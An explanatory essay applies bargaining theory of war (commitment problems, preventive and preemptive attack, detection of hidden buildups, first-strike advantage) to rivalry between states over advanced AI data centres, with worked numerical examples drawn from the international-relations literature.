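# How warning time and the visibility of a buildup affect conflict between states and AI systems with advanced AI

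## What are warning time and visibility, and why might they decide between war and a deal?

Warning time is the time between a state learning of a rival's buildup of weapons or technology and the day the rival can use what it has built. Visibility is the probability that the state learns of the buildup before that day. Both concepts are used in the study of arms races, surprise attack and arms control. They now also come up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where a buildup consists of computer chips, the buildings that house them, and software that outsiders mostly cannot see.

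Suppose state B's intelligence service reports that a rival, state A, is building a very large AI data centre, which is now half finished. Analysts think the systems A will run there could design better weapons and break into military networks, and that A would then get its way in disputes where it now has to compromise. B can bargain by offering something in return for limits on the site, race by building its own data centre, or attack by bombing or sabotaging the site before it is finished. Which option makes sense depends a good deal on when the report arrived and what it leaves out.

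### Why war is a puzzle

War is destructive even for the side that wins. The political scientist Fearon (1995) built a theory on that fact in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. If two states can foresee roughly how a war would come out, they can agree to something like that outcome now and keep the soldiers, money and cities that the fighting would have used up. So a state's strong desire for something, or its expectation of winning, explains very little about why it fought. An explanation has to show what kept the two sides from a deal they both would have preferred.

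Suppose A and B divide something worth 1 in total, and let x be A's share. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs A an amount c<sub>A</sub> and B an amount c<sub>B</sub>. A expects p − c<sub>A</sub> from war, so it will accept any x above that. B expects 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>, so it will accept any x below p + c<sub>B</sub>. The values of x between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> form the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to war. With even odds and costs of 0.1 each, it runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so some deal exists as long as fighting costs anything.

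These costs are relative to the stakes, so a state that has little to gain from winning has a high c even if the war would be mild. Leaders who think their state's whole future depends on who first builds very advanced AI will have a low c and therefore see a narrow range. The result also holds only if the two sides can divide the prize. Fearon grants that an indivisible prize could cause a war in principle, but doubts that it often does, because states can add payments or trade one issue against another.

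### How a deal can fail anyway

One obstacle to a deal is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to mislead. Suppose A privately puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while B puts its own at 0.6. If war would cost each side 0.1 of the value at stake, A will not settle for less than 0.7 of that value and B will not settle for less than 0.5. These demands add up to 1.2, so no division can meet both.

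Talking does not easily resolve this, since a weak state would also claim to be strong. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. But as Fearon points out, the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it announced that it was stronger than they thought, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Russia refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria, and Japan went to war.

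The other obstacle, the commitment problem, can arise even when neither side has secrets. A deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. In the data centre example, A and B might each have a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, but A's chance would rise to 0.8 once the site is running. That is a power shift, a change in what each side could expect to win by fighting. After the shift, A can demand 0.9 of whatever they are dividing, since B would expect only 0.1 from resisting. B can expect 0.4 by fighting today. To avoid an attack now, A would gladly promise to keep taking only half. But no court or police force above states can make A keep that promise, and B can see that A will have a strong incentive to break it.

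A could try to compensate B in advance. In Fearon's model, the most A can offer is everything until the shift arrives. If w is the share of the total value, present and future, that falls before the shift, B gets w + 0.1(1 − w), which reaches 0.4 only if w is at least a third. If B discounts the future at 5 percent a year, the shift has to be at least about eight years away. An 18-month construction project leaves far too little time, so a deal would have to address the source of the shift, say by capping the data centre or giving B a share of what it produces. Fearon sees a precedent in classical European diplomacy, where states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains.

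This reasoning applies even if B fears only the peace terms a stronger A would impose, and not an attack. German leaders in 1914 watched Russia's army grow and worried about what a more powerful Russia would do in the Balkans, where Austria-Hungary was vulnerable. Nobody could have enforced a Russian promise to hold back. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

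The shift in power might be far larger with AI. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would more likely than not gain a lead so great that no one could punish it for breaking a treaty. If so, a treaty signed beforehand would depend entirely on that country's goodwill.

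### Preventive and preemptive attack

An attack on the half-built data centre would start a preventive war, one meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Levy's short survey of the concept, *Preventive War*, describes its logic as "better now than later". In a preemptive attack, the attacker thinks the other side is about to strike and wants the advantage of going first. Bombing A's airfields because A's bombers are being loaded for a raid would be preemptive. According to Levy, a state that preempts would prefer no war but thinks one is coming anyway, while a state that acts preventively wants the war now to avoid risking a worse one later.

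Writers on AI often fail to distinguish preemptive from preventive war. The LessWrong post, for instance, uses "pre-emptive war" for an attack that would keep a rival from reaching superintelligence, which in Levy's terms is preventive. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Weapons that can survive a first strike make preemption less attractive, but they do not stop a rival from building a data centre, so the motive for a preventive attack remains.

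In an earlier paper, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy tied the strength of the preventive motive to how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, and how likely it thinks a later war is. The survey adds that speed should matter because a fast shift leaves the declining state less time to arm, find allies or come to terms with its rival, and force becomes more likely as those options disappear. These are tendencies, and Levy knows of no war that the preventive motive was enough to cause on its own.

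### Counting the months

B needs time to arm, find allies and negotiate, and whether it has enough can be calculated with a few subtractions. The table lists the quantities involved for two buildups that B discovers equally late.

| Term | Meaning | Slow buildup | Fast buildup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildup time | From A's decision to build a capability until A can use it | 18 months | 9 months |
| Detection delay | From the start of the buildup until B knows of it | 9 months | 9 months |
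| Warning time | Buildup time minus detection delay | 9 months | 0 months |
| Response time | What B needs to decide and to act effectively | 4 months | 4 months |
| Response window | Buildup time minus response time: how late a finding can come and still be useful | 14 months | 5 months |

In the slow case, B has nine months of warning and needs four. It can send envoys, check its facts and still have time to act if the talks fail. In the fast case, B's spies and satellites are just as good, but A builds twice as fast, so B learns of the capability on the day it is ready. B would have had to learn of it by month five to have the four months it needs.

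Response time is easy to underrate because it includes the time officials need to believe a report, agree on what it means and choose a response, as well as the time they need to act. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites a 1989 American assessment of verification for START, a treaty limiting nuclear arms. The assessment treated collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks.

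Gan makes this calculation for a pause in AI development agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the follower cheats, the leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower draws level. In the model, both countries' chip stocks double every six months during the pause, so the later the follower starts cheating, the faster it catches up. It needs 12 months if it starts on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 if it starts after two. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. The figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates for any real country's programme, but the effect requires only that the pause holds back research while chips accumulate.

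A shorter buildup is also less visible. Gan treats findings as arriving at random at a steady monthly rate m, so the chance of at least one finding within w months is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>. Suppose a finding takes nine months on average, so m is 1/9. B then has an 86 percent chance of discovering the 18-month buildup before it is complete, but only a 63 percent chance of discovering the 9-month one. The chance of discovering it while there is still time to respond drops more steeply, from 79 percent to 43 percent.

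AI might shorten buildups of other weapons as well as its own. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing research ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made about a century's worth of progress at the old pace, and navies that rely on submarines staying hidden would still be commissioning boats designed for conditions before the speedup. They do not forecast when or whether this will happen.

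### What B may not see

So far we have assumed that B either knows about the buildup or doesn't. In practice, B can know that A is building something but have little idea how good it is, or know how good it is but not what A wants it for.

B first needs to know whether a buildup exists. If it cannot tell, it may act on suspicion and start a mistaken war, meaning a preventive war against a state that was not building the feared capability. Researchers use models of hidden arming to work out when a state would take that risk. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that outsiders can mostly find data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more (one equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) if nobody hides them. But better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given capability requires, so the sites that matter may shrink.

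Capability is harder to judge from outside. Satellite pictures give a fair idea of how many chips a building can hold, but almost no idea of what the chips are running. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by the research organisation RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that AI has no visible indicator like a missile count, because the progress is in data, code and private computing clusters, and that the resulting uncertainty leads rivals to miscalculate. Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A false belief that a rival is close to being able to disarm them could therefore set off a preventive attack as readily as a true one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise expect different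 parties to reach different conclusions about how AI changes the balance of power, so two states might go to war because each thinks it has a good chance of winning, as in the example where the demands add up to 1.2.

A may also not know what its own AI system can do, which is much less of a problem with missiles. As Pruet and colleagues note, a model that fails at a task when it reasons briefly may succeed when its operators give it enough computing power to reason for longer. A's own tests can therefore understate what the system will do later. This is not private information, since nobody has it, but two governments can still reach incompatible estimates from the same uncertain evidence. Fearon would attribute that disagreement to the limits of human reasoning, and it can also close the bargaining range.

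B may also struggle to tell what a data centre is for, because the same one can be used to serve paying customers, look for new drugs or plan cyberattacks. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology, which has a narrow range of uses and facilities that can be observed. They argue that civilian and military AI often work in the same way, and that inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Even if A answered honestly about a cluster's purpose, it could later switch the cluster from customer service to weapons research by changing the software, without constructing a new building. B would therefore face the commitment problem again, with very little warning.

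## When does a hidden buildup lead to war?

Many power shifts involve no decision like A's to build a data centre. One country's economy or population grows faster than its neighbour's, and after some decades it has the stronger army. Both governments can watch this happen for years and still go to war over it. Secrecy plays no part in these cases, so they are a useful baseline for judging how much danger secrecy adds.

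### Power shifts that nobody chooses

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a war between states that know everything about each other. As an illustration, suppose two states divide something worth 1 in every round, forever, and value a benefit one round away at 0.9 of the same benefit now. The whole stream is then worth 10. Either state can fight for all of it at any time, but fighting destroys a fifth of its value. With even odds of winning, each state can expect 4 on average from fighting today.

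Now suppose both know that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.9 next round and stay there. From then on, A can insist on 0.72 per round, which is what it could expect from a war, and B keeps 0.28. As in Fearon's model, the most A can offer B to make up for this is everything until the shift, which here is a single round. B would then get 1 now and 2.52 from all later rounds, for a total of 3.52. It could get 4 by fighting now, so it attacks.

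A single round of concessions could make up for a rise to about 0.83, but no further. The pace matters too. If A's chance goes to 0.7 in the next round and reaches 0.9 only in the round after, A can give B everything for two rounds. B's peaceful total is then 4.17, and it has no reason to fight. In Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when

δM<sub>A</sub>′ − M<sub>A</sub> > V − (M<sub>A</sub> + M<sub>B</sub>)

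Here M<sub>A</sub> and M<sub>B</sub> are what A and B could each secure by fighting now, M<sub>A</sub>′ is what A could secure next round, V is the total value, and δ is the discount factor, which is 0.9 in the example. The left side is how much power shifts in one round. The right side is the value a war would waste, which is all the two states have to bargain with. For the sudden shift, the left side is 2.48 and the right side is 2. When the same shift takes two rounds, the left side never exceeds 1.04.

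Powell finds the same mechanism in studies of coups and civil wars. He thinks it also explains wars over a prize that can't be divided, which Fearon had treated as a separate possible cause of war. Two states that can't split a territory could avoid the losses of war by drawing lots for it, with each state's odds equal to its chance of winning the war. They don't because the loser of the draw would have no reason to accept the result.

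B also has a commitment problem. Fearon notes that if B could bind itself to fight later rather than give in to a stronger A's demands, its bargaining power would not fall and it would not need to attack now. But once A is strong, giving in will be the better option for B, and A knows it. A could remove B's motive to attack by capping the source of its own growing power, but a country can hardly slow its own economy to do this, whereas one considering a weapons programme can choose not to start it.

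### Power shifts that a state chooses

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, treat the power shift as an investment of this kind. A pays for it now and becomes stronger only later, and in the meantime B may find out and attack. Their basic model has two rounds, with the moves in this order:

1. A decides in secret whether to invest, at a cost k.
2. B's intelligence service looks for a programme. If there is one, B detects it with probability p, the visibility of the buildup. If there is none, B never gets an alarm.
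3. B either attacks, which stops any programme, or offers A a share of the prize.
4. In the second round, an investment that B did not stop has made A stronger, and B has to offer A more to avoid a war.

An alarm proves that A is arming, but without one, B cannot tell whether A is innocent or is arming undetected.

Two other quantities matter. The effect of militarization, E, is how much more A could expect from a war once armed, discounted to today's value. B would have to concede that much, so E is both A's gain and B's loss. The cost of preventive war, C, is the value a war would destroy.

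If E is no larger than k, arming does not pay and A leaves it alone. If E is no larger than C, an attack would cost B more than it saves, so A arms and B lives with the result. That leaves the case in which A would gain from arming and B would gain from stopping it. A's investment then pays off only if B misses it, which happens with probability 1 − p. A stays unarmed, and there is peace, as long as

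(1 − p)E ≤ k

Full visibility therefore always brings peace in this model. If p is 1, the left side is zero, and A would be paying for a programme that B is certain to find. A therefore starts the programme only if B would not attack over it. Powell's states fought in full view of each other because A could not stop its own rise. In this model A can stop, so war requires a buildup that B might miss.

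### The odds in a worked example

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.5 now and would be 0.9 with the finished weapon, and the future again counts for 0.9 of the present. A war costs each side 0.1, so C is 0.2. A can expect 0.4 from a war today and 0.8 once armed, a gain of 0.4, so E is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. If the investment costs 0.09, peace requires (1 − p) × 0.36 to be at most 0.09, so B has to detect at least 75 percent of buildups.

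Below 75 percent, neither state can settle on a fixed policy. If B always kept the peace when it had no alarm, A would arm. If A always armed, B would attack even without an alarm, and A would have wasted its money. If A never armed, B could safely keep the peace. In the only stable outcome, A arms with probability q, and B keeps the peace with probability r when it has no alarm.

Each probability has to leave the other side with nothing to choose between its options. A is indifferent about arming when the cost equals the expected gain, k = (1 − p)rE. This gives

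r = k / [(1 − p)E]

When B has no alarm, the chance that A is arming anyway is q(1 − p)/(1 − qp). An attack saves B the amount E multiplied by that chance, and costs C. B is therefore indifferent when the chance equals C/E, here about 56 percent. Solving for q gives

q = 1 / [p + (1 − p)E/C]

At a visibility of 0.5, the chance that B attacks when it detects nothing, r, is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The chance that A arms, q, is 1/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.714. In 1,000 such rivalries, A arms in 714. B detects the programme in 357 of these and attacks every time. In the other 357, B detects nothing but attacks in 179 on suspicion. A does not arm in the remaining 286 rivalries, and B attacks in 143 of them. That makes 679 wars, of which 143, or 21 percent, are mistaken because A had not armed.

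| Visibility | A arms | B keeps the peace after no alarm | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken | A completes the buildup without a war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 31% | 73% | 37% | 15% |
| 50% | 71% | 50% | 68% | 21% | 18% |
| 70% | 81% | 83% | 64% | 5% | 20% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 100% | 0% | none | 0% |

These percentages depend on the numbers chosen and apply only to rivalries in which arming and attacking would both be worthwhile. But Debs and Monteiro prove the general result that better visibility makes the conditions for war harder to meet and, where war remains possible, makes it less likely and less often mistaken.

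Raising visibility from 20 to 70 percent lowers the chance of war by only nine percentage points. Its main benefit is that B attacks far fewer innocent states. The chance of war is still 62.5 percent just below the threshold, then drops to zero. That sudden drop depends on both governments knowing p, k, E and C exactly. If they had only rough estimates, the chance of war would presumably fall more gradually.

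A also arms more often as visibility improves, up to the point where it stops arming altogether. With better intelligence, the absence of an alarm is stronger evidence that A is not arming, so B attacks less often on suspicion, and A can risk arming more often.

The threshold is 1 − k/E, where k is the cost of A's investment and E is the gain from it, so it rises as the cost falls relative to the gain. If the investment cost a hundredth of the gain, B would need to detect 99 percent of buildups. A government that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage might see a data centre in roughly those terms, and B would then need almost perfect intelligence to deter it.

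Buildup time affects the outcome through p, B's chance of discovering the buildup in time. That chance was 79 percent for the 18-month buildup and 43 percent for the 9-month buildup. With those values in the present example, the 18-month buildup is just visible enough for peace, while the 9-month buildup leads to war with a probability of 69 percent.

### Rivalries without an end date

The two-round model ends before A can try again to arm. In Debs and Monteiro's longer version, a finished weapon is permanent, and a preventive war prevents A from arming for N rounds, a number they call the effectiveness of the war.

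With the same numbers, the threat of attack now deters A from arming only if visibility is at least 97.5 percent. A pays the 0.09 once and collects the benefit in every later round, so even a small chance of success is worth the money.

B can also persuade A to stay unarmed by offering it more in each round than its present strength would earn. According to Debs and Monteiro's formula, such a deal holds at a visibility of 72 percent or more if a war would set A back by one round, and at 87 percent or more if it would set A back by five. These concessions give B a reason to attack, since a war would free it from making them, and for longer if the war's effects last longer. Greater patience doesn't always help. A more patient A demands more for staying unarmed, and in some cases no such deal works however much both sides value the future.

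More effective preventive war thus makes war possible in more situations, but once war is possible, greater effectiveness makes it less likely and more often mistaken. B gains more from a war that sets A back for longer, so A has to arm less often to keep B from attacking every time. The rate at which B attacks without an alarm does not change, because it depends on the costs and benefits of arming for A. As a result, a larger share of the states B attacks have not armed.

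At 70 percent visibility, increasing N from one round to five raises the mistaken share from 87 to 95 percent, while the chance of war in a round when A is free to arm stays near 92 percent. No pair of states fights that often, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect. Still, they suggest that a state with a very good means of destroying programmes would have reason to worry about how many of its targets were real.

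### How much depends on the assumptions

The model's peaceful result depends on the assumption that there are no false alarms. Suppose instead that B's intelligence service detects 90 percent of real programmes but also reports a programme in 5 percent of the cases where there is none. If A never armed, every alarm would be false and B would have no reason to act on one. A could then arm safely, so it would do so at least occasionally.

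With the payoffs of the two-round example, A arms about 6 percent of the time, B attacks after 83 percent of alarms, and the chance of war is about 9 percent. About 44 percent of these wars are mistaken. Without false alarms, a visibility of 90 percent would have guaranteed peace. Raising it to 100 percent while false alarms continue only lowers the chance of war to about 8 percent. High visibility therefore still makes war uncommon when there are false alarms, but it no longer guarantees peace.

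Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder*, also drop the assumption of reliable intelligence, and they let the suspected state refuse inspections. Only that state knows how much an inspection would harm it. They find that a rival with highly accurate intelligence is less inclined to attack than one with less accurate intelligence, which agrees with Debs and Monteiro. But in their model, the rival can still attack a state that has built no bomb, even after its intelligence service correctly reports this. The rival cannot tell that the report is correct, and it attacks after the state refuses inspectors.

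In a second paper, *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (2018), they add uncertainty about why a state refuses. A state without a bomb might refuse because it wants to deter an attack, or because it wants to provoke one and win support at home and abroad. The same outcome can occur with this uncertainty.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, B also gets only one report per round. In Bas and Coe's model (2016, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*), B watches A's programme over time, and chance determines when the programme advances and when B learns of it. Unless the two states reach a deal, B waits to attack until the weapon seems imminent. Waiting can prevent an unnecessary war, but sometimes A finishes first and takes B by surprise.

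The model also makes the simplifying assumption that only A can invest, so B cannot respond by building its own data centre. In a separate model, Fearon lets both states arm. If the two are alike, they either build up to the lowest level of arms at which neither could make an attack worthwhile by suddenly arming further, or they fight at the outset because reaching that level would cost too much. Peace is more likely when weapons favour defence and neither side much wants the other's territory. B can therefore join an arms race instead of starting a preventive war, but only if the race is affordable and ends at a level of arms where neither side would gain by attacking.

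In Debs and Monteiro's model, an attack always stops the programme, at least for a time. If it did so only with probability s, B would avoid an expected loss of sE by attacking but would lose C in the fighting. In the two-round example, B would not attack even a programme it was sure about unless s were above 56 percent. If the chance is lower, A arms, B tolerates it, and there is peace on terms B dislikes. An attack on a data centre might have such a low chance of success if copies of its software were stored elsewhere.

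The final assumption is that A knows exactly what B will tolerate. In Schram's (2020) *When Deterrence Fails*, B sees A's investment, but A does not know how much of it B will accept. B can also choose a limited attack, which Schram calls hassling, such as an airstrike on one reactor or a cyberattack. B knows more than A does about how good B is at hassling.

Schram shows that B can end up worse off when it is better at limited attacks. These do less damage than a war, so A has less reason to hold back when it expects a strike rather than an invasion. In one of his numerical examples, an improvement in B's publicly known ability to carry out limited attacks leads A to raise its investment from 0.625 to 0.825 on the model's scale, and the chance of war rises from zero to 20 percent. B is still willing to go to war if its limited options are weaker than A hoped, and A accepts that risk, so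 war can break out even though B sees the buildup clearly.

### States that prefer to leave their rivals guessing

In Debs and Monteiro's model, neither side starts with secrets about its strength or resolve. The uncertainty arises because A may or may not have armed. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) reach a similar conclusion for a large class of models in which two states build up their forces before bargaining. Each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. Once both have armed, each has private information that can make bargaining fail. Exchanging information before the buildup would not prevent this, because neither state has anything to reveal yet.

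*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) explains why a state with no hidden weapons might refuse inspectors, even though they could clear it. In the model, a small power can try to acquire advanced weapons, and the attempt may fail. The small power then decides whether to admit inspectors, who are cheap and never wrong. Finally, a big power decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove who never wants to attack, a hawk who always does, or an opportunist who attacks only if the small power is likely enough to be unarmed.

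If inspections always reveal the truth, an unarmed small power is exposed to the opportunists, so every small power tries to arm. If nobody can check, the opportunists have to consider that any small power may be armed. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt". It gives an unarmed small power some of the protection of a weapon without the expense, so if weapons are costly enough, the small power will sometimes choose not to build them.

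Doubt about which states are armed protects unarmed states only if armed states also keep quiet. Otherwise, silence would show that a state is unarmed. In the model, armed states keep quiet because they might be attacked if they revealed their weapons. A few small powers might pass weapons to terrorists, and these powers gain the most from having weapons, so a state that revealed its arsenal would look like one of them.

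Hawks and doves in the big power benefit from ambiguity because it makes the small power less likely to arm, and they would ignore an inspector's report anyway. Some opportunists want the report, and without it they sometimes attack a small power that turns out to be armed. Because of these mistakes, ambiguity can help the big power and hurt the small one. In another equilibrium, the big power's opportunists demand inspections in tough language. The small power arms in anticipation and lets inspectors in only if it has succeeded in arming.

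This seems to contradict Debs and Monteiro, for whom visibility stops a state from arming, but the two models differ over when the rival gets its information. In Debs and Monteiro's model, B discovers an unfinished programme and can still prevent the weapon. In Baliga and Sjöström's, inspectors arrive after the attempt to arm has succeeded or failed, and the big power learns from their findings whether an attack would be safe. The rivals' motives also differ, since Debs and Monteiro's B has no wish to attack an A that it knows to be unarmed, while an opportunistic big power would attack a state it knows to be weak. So inspections are more likely to discourage arming if they come early and if the inspected state has some protection once it has shown that it is weak.

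*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* examines a country with two enemies, one that would attack if the country looked weak and another that would attack if it seemed to be building up its strength. The country's best policy is sometimes to stay ambiguous about its strength with both, depending on how hawkish the enemies are and how good their intelligence is.

Saddam Hussein described something like this after his capture in the 2003 Iraq war. As Schram recounts, he told an American interrogator that he had kept inspectors out mainly because he feared Iran would learn of Iraq's weaknesses. He thought Iraq could withstand another American strike like the four-day bombing of 1998. A captured leader has reasons to distort his account, but recordings of his earlier meetings with advisers also show them expecting airstrikes rather than ground troops.

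## When does short warning lead to war?

In the models of hidden arming, B attacks because A will be stronger once it finishes its weapon. Two states that already have their weapons can also go to war if each would do much better by attacking first than by waiting for the other to attack. The size of that advantage depends on how much warning the victim gets, which here is days, hours or minutes. Preparing an attack is a short buildup, in which crews load bombers and troops move to the border. The victim's warning time is the time between when it notices this buildup and when the attack begins.

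### The advantage of striking first

Fearon compares the two states to a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff to protect them, neither can convincingly promise not to shoot. Expecting to meet again doesn't help, because whoever is shot first won't be alive to retaliate.

In the bargaining model, let p be A's chance of winning if both sides attack at once, f the amount that striking first adds to a state's chance of winning, and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> the two sides' costs of war. A wins with probability p + f if it strikes first and p − f if B does. A will leave B alone only if A's peaceful share is more than p + f − c<sub>A</sub>, and B will leave A alone only if A's share is less than p − f + c<sub>B</sub>. The first-strike advantage narrows the range of shares that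 both sides accept by 2f, and no such share exists once 2f reaches c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>. With even odds and costs of 0.1 each, that range is between 0.4 and 0.6 when f is 0, and it vanishes when f reaches 0.1.

| Advantage of striking first (f) | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have | Width of the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
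| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.45 | none |

Even in the last row, both states would prefer an even split to a war they start at the same moment, which would be worth only 0.4 to each. But either could expect 0.55 from attacking an unprepared rival, so neither can trust the other to keep to the split.

Warning lowers f. In June 1967 Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours. Planes that had dispersed or taken off would have been much harder to destroy. Suppose complete surprise is worth 0.15 to the attacker and a timely warning cancels that advantage. If the victim gets a timely warning in one case out of three, f falls to 0.10, which is just low enough for the range to reopen. If it gets one in two cases out of three, f falls to 0.05 and the range runs from 0.45 to 0.55. A warning is timely only if it gives the victim enough time to respond. Ten hours is plenty for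 an air force on alert, but not for an army that takes two days to call up its reserves.

People use "offensive advantage" for things with different effects. Fearon points out that if attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the range of bargains both sides prefer to war narrows, but they can still keep a bargain. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, governments that care most about survival may become more cautious.

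Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes a war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 apparently believed that striking first gave a very large advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology before that summer. They began to worry about losing the first move only late in the crisis, and even then they weighed it against the political damage of attacking first. Fearon thinks the belief contributed to war by narrowing the range of settlements that both sides preferred to fighting, so that a few moves meant to show resolve were enough to commit them to war.

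### Fear of the other side's fear

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar thinks so. Schelling asks whether such fears can reinforce each other until two rational opponents fight a war that neither wants.

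In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim of one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side knows there is a probability u that the other will attack anyway, through error or madness. A side that holds back can expect (1 − u) − 0.5u, and a side that attacks can expect 0.5(1 − u), so holding back is better as long as u is below 0.5. When u is 0.2, holding back is worth 0.7 and attacking is worth 0.4, but when u is 0.8, holding back is worth −0.2 and attacking is worth 0.1.

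When u is 0.2 for both sides, neither has a reason to attack, and each can see that the other has none. When u is above 0.5 for even one side, the other attacks in self-defence and both end up fighting. Further reasoning about what each side thinks the other is thinking changes neither result, so there is no spiral.

Better warning raises the limit. If an attempted surprise succeeded only half the time, attacking would remain unattractive until u reached 0.75. A state can therefore gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise a rival, or by paying for the rival's warning system. Schelling compares the rivals to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault, where one partner should buy the other a padlock if he can't afford it.

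A spiral does appear once Schelling gives both sides imperfect warning systems. Such a system may miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and officers who demand less evidence before reacting will miss fewer bombers but react to more seagulls. When A thinks an attack is more likely, it lowers its standard of evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. B then has reason to lower its own standard. If each side's risk of a mistaken attack rises by half of any increase in the other's, an initial rise of one percentage point on both sides grows to two points on each side. If it rises by nine tenths of any such increase, the same initial rise grows to ten points.

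Both sides would be safer if each demanded more evidence, and in some versions of the model they would be better off with no warning systems at all. But they would have trouble checking that the other was keeping an agreement to demand more evidence, because an inspector can count radars but can't see how long a general will wait to be sure. Schelling therefore looks to changes that both sides can observe, such as more accurate warning systems or forces that are badly suited to surprise attack. In his model, though, better warning technology can still backfire if its owner starts reacting to weaker evidence.

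According to Fearon, Powell later argued that reciprocal fear cannot build up between rational adversaries. This is consistent with the version of Schelling's model that has no warning systems. The danger seems to come more from fallible equipment and the rules people set for acting on its warnings than from suspicion alone.

### Saving a surprise for later

A state that could surprise its rival today may still prefer to wait. Someone who uses a cracked code, a double agent or a secret weapon usually reveals it, and then can't use it again. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, treated this as a problem of when to spend a resource that might matter more in a later crisis. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to attacks on computer systems. The owner picks a threshold and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach it. The resource is then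 worth

V = gG / [1 − δP + gδ(P − S)]

where g is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is their average size when they do, and δ is the discount factor. P is the chance that the resource survives another year if the owner doesn't use it, and S is the chance that it survives if the owner does.

Suppose a roll of a die sets the stakes each year, δ is 0.9, and the resource works only once, so S is zero. If the resource has a 90 percent chance of staying secret for another year, the owner should wait for a roll of 4 or higher. If the chance is only 50 percent, the owner should use it on a 2 or higher. To represent a world where a few crises matter far more than ordinary years, suppose instead that the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. An owner with a 90 percent chance of keeping the secret should then wait for a 16 or 32.

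A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence that a rival has no surprise ready. Axelrod warns that just when the stakes become large, leaders may be overconfident that they can predict an opponent. He adds that better observation may increase the potential for deception, presumably because a rival that knows what a government looks for in satellite images can stage it.

An owner who expects to lose a secret soon has an incentive to use it quickly. Axelrod and Iliev think this helps explain the timing of Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The worm relied on four unknown software flaws, and anyone who found and fixed one of them could have made it useless.

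### When attacking is easier than defending

First-strike advantage is how much a side gains by attacking before its opponent does. Writers often confuse it with the offense-defense balance, which is how much easier it is to attack successfully than to defend, whoever moves first. A state with a generally cheap and reliable defence could still be badly hurt by an attack that caught its aircraft on the ground.

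In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its neighbour less safe. He described four possible worlds, which differ in the balance between offence and defence and in whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell offensive from defensive arms** | The most dangerous world. States that only want safety buy the same weapons as aggressors and are tempted to strike first. Europe's leaders in 1914 believed something close to this. | The dilemma remains, but each state can be fairly safe without frightening the other much. Most of history looks like this. |
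| **States can tell them apart** | A state can arm without alarming others, but aggression may pay. A neighbour that starts buying offensive arms gives warning. | The safest world. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and an aggressor gives itself away. |

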